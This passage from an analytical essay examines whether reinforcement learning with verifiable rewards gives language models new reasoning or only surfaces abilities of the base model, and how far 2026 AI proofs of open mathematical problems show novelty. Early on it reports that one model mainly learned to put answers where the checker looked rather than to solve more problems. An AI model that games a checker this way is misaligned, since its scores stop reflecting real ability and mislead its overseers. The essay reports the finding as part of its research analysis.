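If RLVR only brings out what a base model can already do, a much smaller intervention might have the same effect. Du and colleagues found this largely true of the early stages of training. They trained one sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. They trained it on activations from every stage of RLVR so that they could follow the same features throughout.

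In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the features that grew most were those that respond to arithmetic signs, breaks between steps and the marks around formulas. Features for the people, things and units in the problem shrank. These shifts matched the change in the model's scores.

| | Before RLVR | After RLVR | Features added by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the required format | 5.0% | 17.5% | 19.2% |
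| Right answer in any format | 27.5% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| Required format, right or wrong | 9.2% | 53.3% | 60.0% |

The model had mostly learned to put its answer where the checker looked for it. In one case it got the correct answer, 7, both before and after training, but put the required tags around it only after training. In the last column, Du and colleagues skipped RLVR and added the growing features directly to the untrained model's activations, which had about the same effect.

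Longer training had a larger effect. After another 2,000 updates, 40.8% of answers were right, counting those in any format, compared with 30.0% for the starting model in that test. This fits the argument of *ProRL* only weakly, because the confidence intervals that Du and colleagues give for similar scores extend about eight points either side, so an 11-point gain isn't much larger than the noise.

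They also compared RLVR with a prompt containing a few worked examples. On GSM8K, the examples raised a base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached with RLVR. On the harder MATH-500 benchmark, the examples raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RLVR raised it to 61.4%.

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made Olmo-3-7B, a base model from the Allen Institute, begin each response with two fixed tokens (a full stop and blank line, then "Okay") and write the rest itself. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with RLVR. Starting with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%.

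The researchers found these openings without using any correct answers. They listed 20 openings that a model was likely to write, sampled 16 solutions after each one on 30 practice problems, and chose the opening whose solutions agreed most often on the final answer. Training the models with RLVR made them more likely to start with the same openings. After the first two tokens, the base and trained versions of a model gave similar probabilities to each next token when continuing the same text.

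"Okay" seems to work as an opening because of what usually follows it in training. It opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's midtraining text. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token midtraining mix and trained the model on it. With "Chicken" as the opening, accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited mix. After a separate edit that replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the instruction "Think duck duck goose" produced 17% correct answers, about as many as "Think step by step" (15%).

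This supports part of premise 4. A model starts to reason after a familiar cue, and the cue's meaning may be irrelevant. But a cue like "Okay" or "Chicken" doesn't contain the solution, and these experiments don't show whether the model recalls the steps or works them out after writing it.

A reasoning pattern can already be in the base model without having been copied from people. The reasoning traces in Olmo's midtraining text, for example, are synthetic, so they came from other models. If those models had gone through RLVR, as seems likely, Olmo was imitating the results of earlier reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B among the openings they tried, and suggest that models may differ because their training text contains different kinds of reasoning data.

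### A few hundred choices

A good opening helped Qwen3-4B less on the AIME problems. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model begin with "Alright", its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from RLVR.

They recovered most of the rest by combining the two models. At each position, they compared the base model's most likely next token with the trained model's. If the tokens matched, they sampled from the base model's probabilities as usual. If the tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's most likely token.

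| How Qwen3-4B wrote its solutions | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model beginning with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, using the base model's own favourite where the two differ | 14.7% |
| Trained model's favourite where the two differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

Most of the borrowed tokens in the successful solutions that Zhang and colleagues examined were ordinary words. Some mattered for obvious reasons. In one solution, after the text reached a total of 809, the borrowed token "Wait" led into a check for double counting. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut accuracy to 4.5%, so the trained model had evidently learned where a check was useful.

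These solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so four per cent amounts to roughly 250 choices per solution that the base model wouldn't have favoured. The base model also couldn't have made those choices by itself, because the method runs both models at every step. The experiment shows that RLVR changed relatively few decisions, but not that the base model could already make them by itself.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from "sharpening", which makes a model's probable solutions more probable without changing their order. A sharpened model replaces each probability with

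$$p_{\text{sharp}}(y)\propto p(y)^{\alpha}$$

where α is greater than 1. With α = 4, three solutions with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 end up at about 0.94, 0.06 and 0.001. If a wrong solution was the favourite before, it becomes an even stronger favourite.

On MATH-500, a method designed to sample from the sharpened base model with α = 4 recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from RLVR, depending on the model. On the AIME, it did not consistently improve on ordinary sampling. The method only approximates the sharpened distribution and often produced repetitive text on long solutions, so these results aren't decisive. They still make it less likely that RLVR only amplifies the base model's existing tendencies.

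Borrowing tokens also unexpectedly helped the combined 4-billion-parameter models solve more problems in 256 attempts (67.5%) than the trained model (61.4%) or the base model (61.6%), although only the lead over the trained model was statistically significant. The combined models kept more of the base model's variety than the trained model did. A trained model's poor results at large *k* may therefore partly reflect how uniform its solutions have become, and so understate the value of what it has learned.

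### Choosing, improving and combining strategies

Nobody can list every solution method in a web corpus, so it is hard to tell whether a trained model's method is new. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) avoided this problem by teaching solution methods to a small Qwen model. They used arithmetic modulo 11 and replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols. In an evaluation problem, the model starts from a known number and carries out a list of operations. In an inversion problem, it gets the result and must find the starting number.

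Suppose that, in arithmetic modulo 11, adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3. A model that reasons backward undoes the operations in reverse order: 3 − 1 = 2, then 2 − 3 = −1, which wraps round to 10. A model that reasons forward builds the equation *x* + 4 = 3 and solves it. Either method can solve both evaluation and inversion problems, but forward reasoning is much easier for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion.

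The researchers fine-tuned models on one or both methods, using problems of two to five operations. They then trained the models with RLVR on problems of six to nine operations, rewarding only the final answer. The table gives the accuracy on these longer problems.

| Methods taught | Type of problem | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | Evaluation | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Forward only | Inversion | 10.7% | 11.0% |
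| Backward only | Evaluation | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| Backward only | Inversion | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | Evaluation | 64.3% | 97.1% |
| Both | Inversion | 27.1% | 94.1% |

Before RLVR, the models that could use both methods selected between them at random, and RLVR quickly trained them to select the right one. It also made the backward method far more reliable on long inversion problems. But a model that could use only the forward method never learned the backward one, even though it was failing nine out of ten inversion problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods in any of their experiments.

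They then asked the models to solve several small problems in a row, using each answer in the next problem. When fine-tuning had included chains of two problems, RLVR extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without such examples, RLVR achieved nothing, although the models could solve the separate parts. This conflicts with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, in which Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) report that RLVR taught a model to combine operations it had learned only separately.

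Qu's experiments suggest how both results could be right. Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 58213 becomes 82135. The other adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping round at 10, so 82135 becomes 12135. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both. Before RLVR, Qu gave each model 64 attempts at each of 150 such problems.

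| Model | Training before RLVR | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Each operation separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Each operation separately | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | The same, plus 100 mixed sequences | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | The same, plus 300 mixed sequences | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100.0% |

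All these models could carry out either operation almost perfectly on its own. The Qwen model in the first row never combined them, so it never earned a reward and learned nothing. Gemma had also failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems. But Qu found in Gemma's training logs that it solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these rare successes were apparently enough for it to start learning.

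Whether RLVR teaches a new combination may therefore depend on whether the model ever produces one by chance. This also explains why researchers who tested models with different starting points can disagree about RLVR in general. In the third row, pass@64 rose from 18% to 48%, so after training the model solved many problems that it had not solved in 64 attempts before. In the last row, the base model could already solve most problems, and RLVR mainly made it more reliable.

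### Chess moves the model rarely considered

Chess lets researchers control the corpus and check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess. They fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before moving, then applied RLVR to chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

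The pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compressed the human games, predicted how well the model solved puzzles after RLVR. The rank correlation was −0.93 with little reinforcement learning and −0.99 with the most. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics.

This shows that RLVR depends heavily on what comes before it. RLVR still added something, since pass@1 kept rising as training went on, but pass@16 hardly changed for the larger models, much as Yue and colleagues would predict.

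The researchers then compared the probability of each move before and after RLVR. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's most probable. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that were already among the most probable. These mixed effects help explain why average accuracy can rise without the model solving many more problems in 16 attempts. Sharpening by a single α fitted the changes only moderately well.

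Shen and colleagues describe the moves that reinforcement learning made more likely as "nearly absent" beforehand, which overstates their rarity. A model that plays a move 4% of the time will play it at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. But a puzzle may need several such moves in a row, and the whole solution is then rare.

### What "already in the base model" can mean

A language model normally gives every token, and therefore every possible text, a nonzero probability. If "already in the base model" means only this, the phrase applies to every correct proof that fits in the model's output, including proofs that nobody has found. It also applies to a network with random parameters that has never seen any text, and nobody would conclude that such a network can reason.

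Qu therefore counts a solution as available only if the model would find it within a realistic number of attempts. This definition is sensible, but there is no natural cutoff for how many attempts are realistic. Whether a solution counts also depends on the sampling method, since many programs exclude improbable tokens.

The cases can be compared by code length, the number of further bits needed to single out the right solutions. If a model gives those solutions a total probability of *p*, the code length is −log₂ *p* bits. This is about 5.6 bits for a solution found in 2% of samples and about 20 bits for one found once in a million samples. An untrained network that spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens would need about 3,300 bits to arrive at a particular 200-token solution. A checker that returns only "right" or "wrong" can guide a model to the first solution after about 50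 attempts and to the second after about a million, but it would never guide the untrained network to the third.

The checker, not the corpus, supplies the missing information about which answers are correct. This matters even if RLVR only reorders solutions that the base model could already write. Pass@256 counts a problem as solved if any of 256 sampled answers is correct, but someone given those answers would still need to know which one to believe. A model that gives the right answer first has gained a useful ability that predicting human text alone had not given it.

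Reinforcement learning doesn't need a human corpus if rewards are frequent enough. Shen and colleagues mention AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which learned by playing itself and became stronger than predecessors that had started from human games. Even random players sometimes win, so AlphaZero could learn from the beginning. But a network that writes random tokens will almost never produce a correct proof, which is why language models start from human text.

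It is harder to decide whether a new combination of old steps is new reasoning. Suppose a pupil who knows her single-digit products and how to add works out long multiplication by trial and error, while a teacher marks only her answers. Every step is familiar to her, but we would say that she has learned to do something new. Gemma's progress from getting no sequences right to getting nearly half right is a small example of the same thing. If the combination still counts as a pattern from the corpus because its parts do, then premise 4 also covers learned procedures, and reproducing those can be inference.

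A lack of new features inside a model doesn't mean that it has no new abilities. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used RLVR to train models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to play Tic-Tac-Toe. The training neither added nor removed information about the game in the models' activations, but it made some of that information more prominent, mainly whose turn it was and how far the game had gone. Before training, the models were given the required answer format and chose the best move at most 8% of the time. After training, they chose it between 27% and 76% of the time, depending on the model and setting. They were using information they already had more effectively. They still chose matching moves on mirrored or rotated boards only a little over half the time, so they had not learned a fully general way to play.

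Inventing a method is a stricter test than combining known steps, and the forward-only models of Krishnamurthy and colleagues didn't invent one. They were trained for only 500 to 1,000 updates, with a penalty for moving far from the fine-tuned model, so the conditions didn't favour invention. Krishnamurthy and colleagues leave open whether longer training on harder problems would produce new methods.

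None of the 2026 experiments used a language model with more than 14 billion parameters, and most of the reinforcement learning runs lasted between 150 and a few thousand updates. Qwen3-4B gained far less from RLVR on AIME problems than R1-Zero, DeepSeek's much larger model. Companies that keep their base models private publish little about their training runs, so only they can check whether the base models would have solved the same problems in 256 attempts.

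## What results absent from the training text show

A model that solves a problem nobody had solved before can't be repeating the solution from its training text. In 2026, models solved several well-known open problems in mathematics. These results are better evidence than high scores on ordinary benchmarks against premise 4, that a chain of thought only reproduces patterns from human text.

### When the test is in the training text

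Benchmark questions and answers often end up on web pages that developers later use for training. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave this as one reason to abandon SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of programming tasks. It compared the problem to handing out the questions and answers before an exam.

OpenAI also audited the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the benchmark. In at least 59.4% of these, the tests rejected correct solutions, so at least 16% of all the benchmark's tasks had this flaw. A score well above 84% would therefore suggest that a model had information about what the tests expected, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

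Testing a model on open problems rules out leaked answers only if no solutions have been published. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, had marked them as open because he didn't know of those papers.

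### Sixty-eight problems from Erdős's list

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested models more carefully, using 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose conjectures he considered difficult and interesting enough that a person's solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They worked without human help or internet access, but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. They had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

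OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Astra solved three more in additional attempts with larger budgets and different settings.

| Problem | What Astra showed | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums can fit into a smaller range than Erdős conjectured | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Graphs that are close enough to two-colourable need at most three colours | 6 of 6 |
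| 126 | The sums of pairs from *n* numbers have at least about √*n* different prime factors between them | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | A graph with enough lines contains every tree of a given size | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | For each fraction α from 1 up to 2, graphs that avoid some particular pattern have at most about *n*<sup>α</sup> lines | 1 of 3 |

Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the four proofs of problem 126 contain three distinct arguments, which give bounds of about *n*<sup>1/8</sup>, *n*<sup>1/3</sup> and *n*<sup>1/2</sup>. A model that had memorised one proof would be unlikely to produce three different arguments.

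Astra still failed on most of the problems, including 56 on which it made a total of 172 attempts. Having to use Lean may have held it back, because it had to prove any known theorem it cited that was missing from Lean's library. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in English and 1.2 million lines in Lean. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from an OpenAI release that month, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

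### What was new in one proof

The proof of Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is short enough that a reader can see which parts were new. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture says that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 lines contains every tree with *k* points. For example, any graph with ten points and eleven lines contains every tree with four points. Before this proof, mathematicians could easily prove a version that required twice as many lines, but had proved the full conjecture only in special cases.

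Adamczewski and Bloom summarise Astra's proof. Take a graph with *n* points and *m* lines, and list its points in every possible order. For each order, count the points that have a line to the first one. Each point comes first in (*n* − 1)! orders, and each line counts once from each end, so the total is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!. Astra proved by induction that for any tree *T* with *k* points,

$$2m(n-1)! \;\le\; C(T) + (k-2)\,n!$$

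Here *C(T)* counts the cases in which the points from the start of the list up to a given position contain a copy of *T* rooted at the first point. If the graph contains no copy of *T*, then *C(T)* is zero, and dividing both sides by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A graph with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 lines must therefore contain *T*.

Induction and counting the same thing in two ways are standard techniques, and the training text surely contains thousands of examples of both. The new part was finding a quantity to count that makes them work here. Choosing that quantity is most of the proof, so the proof took more than filling in a template.

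### OpenAI's manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and grouped the published results into 372 families. The model usually followed one fixed procedure.

Outside mathematicians have had trouble assessing the manuscripts. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) describes most of them as unreadable and reports that only about 42% come with a claimed Lean proof. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that this statement means the same as the original problem. Bloom reviewed the automatically translated statements in the Erdős benchmark because such translation isn't always reliable.

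OpenAI withdrew three preprints the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Manuscripts that nobody has examined closely may also contain mistakes, so three out of 722 isn't an error rate. OpenAI also didn't publish its prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says claims that one agent solved a problem from a single prompt should be treated as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results.

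Number theorists have closely studied one result about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that every relevant zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is only that none has a real part above some fixed number less than 1. OpenAI's main manuscript claims a limit of 7/8, and a companion paper claims the weaker limit of 11/12. With a limit of 7/8, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to 10<sup>16</sup> is off by at most about 10<sup>14</sup>, ignoring smaller factors, compared with about 10<sup>8</sup> for a limit of 1/2.

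The proof builds on an old connection between these zeros and the Möbius function μ(*n*). This function is 0 if the square of a prime divides *n*. Otherwise it is 1 if *n* has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so μ(6) = 1, μ(7) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. Its values give the reciprocal of the zeta function:

$$\frac{1}{\zeta(s)} = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{\mu(n)}{n^s}$$

If the positive and negative terms cancel well enough, the sum converges whenever the real part of *s* is above 7/8. Then 1/ζ(*s*) is finite there and ζ(*s*) can't be zero, but it is difficult to prove that the terms cancel this well.

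*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, describes how the model used a known identity to turn the Möbius values into cubic Gauss sums, which number theorists had long studied. These sums are also the coefficients of a highly symmetric function from earlier work by Kubota and Patterson. The survey found no earlier use of that symmetry to bound sums of Möbius values. It tentatively judges the argument more likely new than not, although it combines known tools.

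Some of the tools came from work by Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł on a different problem. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Dunn calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had expected a proof to need new concepts. According to Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, Dunn believes the 11/12 version is correct, though he and others were still reviewing it in late October.

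Other researchers have adapted the method. *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (2026) replaces the cubic sums with quartic ones and gives a shorter proof, though with a much weaker limit of 599/600. But the Erdős–Sós proof is clearer evidence than this case of what a model can do unaided. Free Press Journal lists this case among the exceptions to OpenAI's fixed procedure, and people edited the write-up for readability.

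### What the model was told

An idea can be absent from the corpus and still reach a model through its prompt. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work, and that OpenAI denies this. If a model's input did contain unpublished ideas, someone who searched only its training text could mistake its result for a new one. To judge what a model contributed, one has to compare its answer with the prompt and any files it could read, as well as the corpus.

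The prompt also matters for the most famous result so far, a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof a day after the release, having run several independent checkers.

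thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who contributed what. The proof descends from an argument by Stepanov, who worked on an analogue of the hypothesis in a different number system. Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, one of them already new, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then went far beyond what he had planned. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, which is hard to reproduce with whole numbers, and Claude suggested how long a chain of constructions would be needed to imitate it.

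On this account, the prompt contained an original idea and Claude added others. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and nobody else can yet tell which ideas came from the prompt and which came from Claude. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematician James Maynard said no human fully understands the proof.

### Measuring novelty

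Researchers have also tried to measure novelty automatically. The simplest method splits a model's output into runs of a few words and counts how many never appear in the training text. This method can count paraphrases as new. For example, "She used 20 of the 23 apples" and "Of her 23 apples, 20 went into lunch" share no run of three words. Using longer runs makes any text seem more original, even if it only rewords a single web page.

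Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compare meanings instead. They use a separate network φ to represent each passage as a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The novelty of an output *y* is its distance from the most similar document *d* in the corpus *C*:

$$\text{novelty}(y) = \min_{d\in C}\bigl(1-\cos(\varphi(y),\varphi(d))\bigr)$$

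If the closest document has a cosine similarity of 0.8, the novelty is 0.2. Because some topics are more common than others, the similarity is also divided by the typical similarity for human writing that wasn't in the corpus. A result of 1 means the model's text is about as close to the corpus as a person's new text would be.

SmolLM and SmolLM2 are two families of small models with public training data. When SmolLM continued a passage written by a person, its novelty score was about 1, while SmolLM2's continuations were slightly less novel. Both wrote text closer to their training data when they had no passage to continue. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions made their output more novel.

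Neither measure shows whether a model has reasoned. A template with new numbers may count as original if the measure is word overlap. A correct long multiplication is close in meaning to a textbook page whether a pupil calculated or copied it. A multiplication with a wrong digit is close to that page too. Nonsense can also seem novel because it resembles nothing in the corpus, so Davydov and colleagues counted only correct answers in their mathematics and question-answering tests.

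Comparing an output with its closest document also reveals little about whether it combines several sources. In August 2026, OpenAI published an Astra proof that some groups, which are basic objects in algebra, lack a property called soficity. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, experts traced the proof's key step to ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the later paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Another proof in the same release used an argument from a 2016 paper without crediting it, so the proof of a new theorem can include a step taken from earlier work.

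### Search with a checker

The new proofs refute the claim that models can only repeat stored strings, but they don't rule out a weaker version of premise 4, in which models recombine procedures from human text on a huge scale and a checker discards the failures.

Some of the evidence fits this description. Earlier in 2026, Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros lie on Riemann's line, a higher minimum than had been proved before. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 other copies of itself vet its approaches. After an OpenAI model solved a famous geometry problem in May, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that AI systems can try all known methods and persist longer than people.

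But a checker can only reject bad proofs, and random steps almost never produce a good one. Astra proved problem 126 in all four attempts, each within 17 hours, so its choice of steps must have been far better than chance. Those choices came from what it had learned through pretraining or reinforcement learning.

Mathematicians also search, and they abandon most of the ideas they try. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even famous problems may need only a small change to a known method. If recombining known procedures doesn't count as inference, then neither does much of published mathematics. Someone could still argue that people understand why a step is promising while models don't, but we can't tell from the proofs whether that's true. OpenAI released only abridged summaries of its model's reasoning for ten of the 372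 families, so outsiders mostly can't check how the model chose its steps.

Success in mathematics also may not carry over to other subjects. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Nothing like Lean can check a wedding plan, so a model can't try hundreds of versions and learn for certain which ones work.

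Mathematicians also have to find the questions, which Adamczewski and Bloom say is often harder than answering them. Their benchmark supplies the questions, so it can't measure this. Claude's result about the share of zeros is a small exception, because Anthropic had asked it to work on the Riemann hypothesis itself and it arrived at this result along the way.
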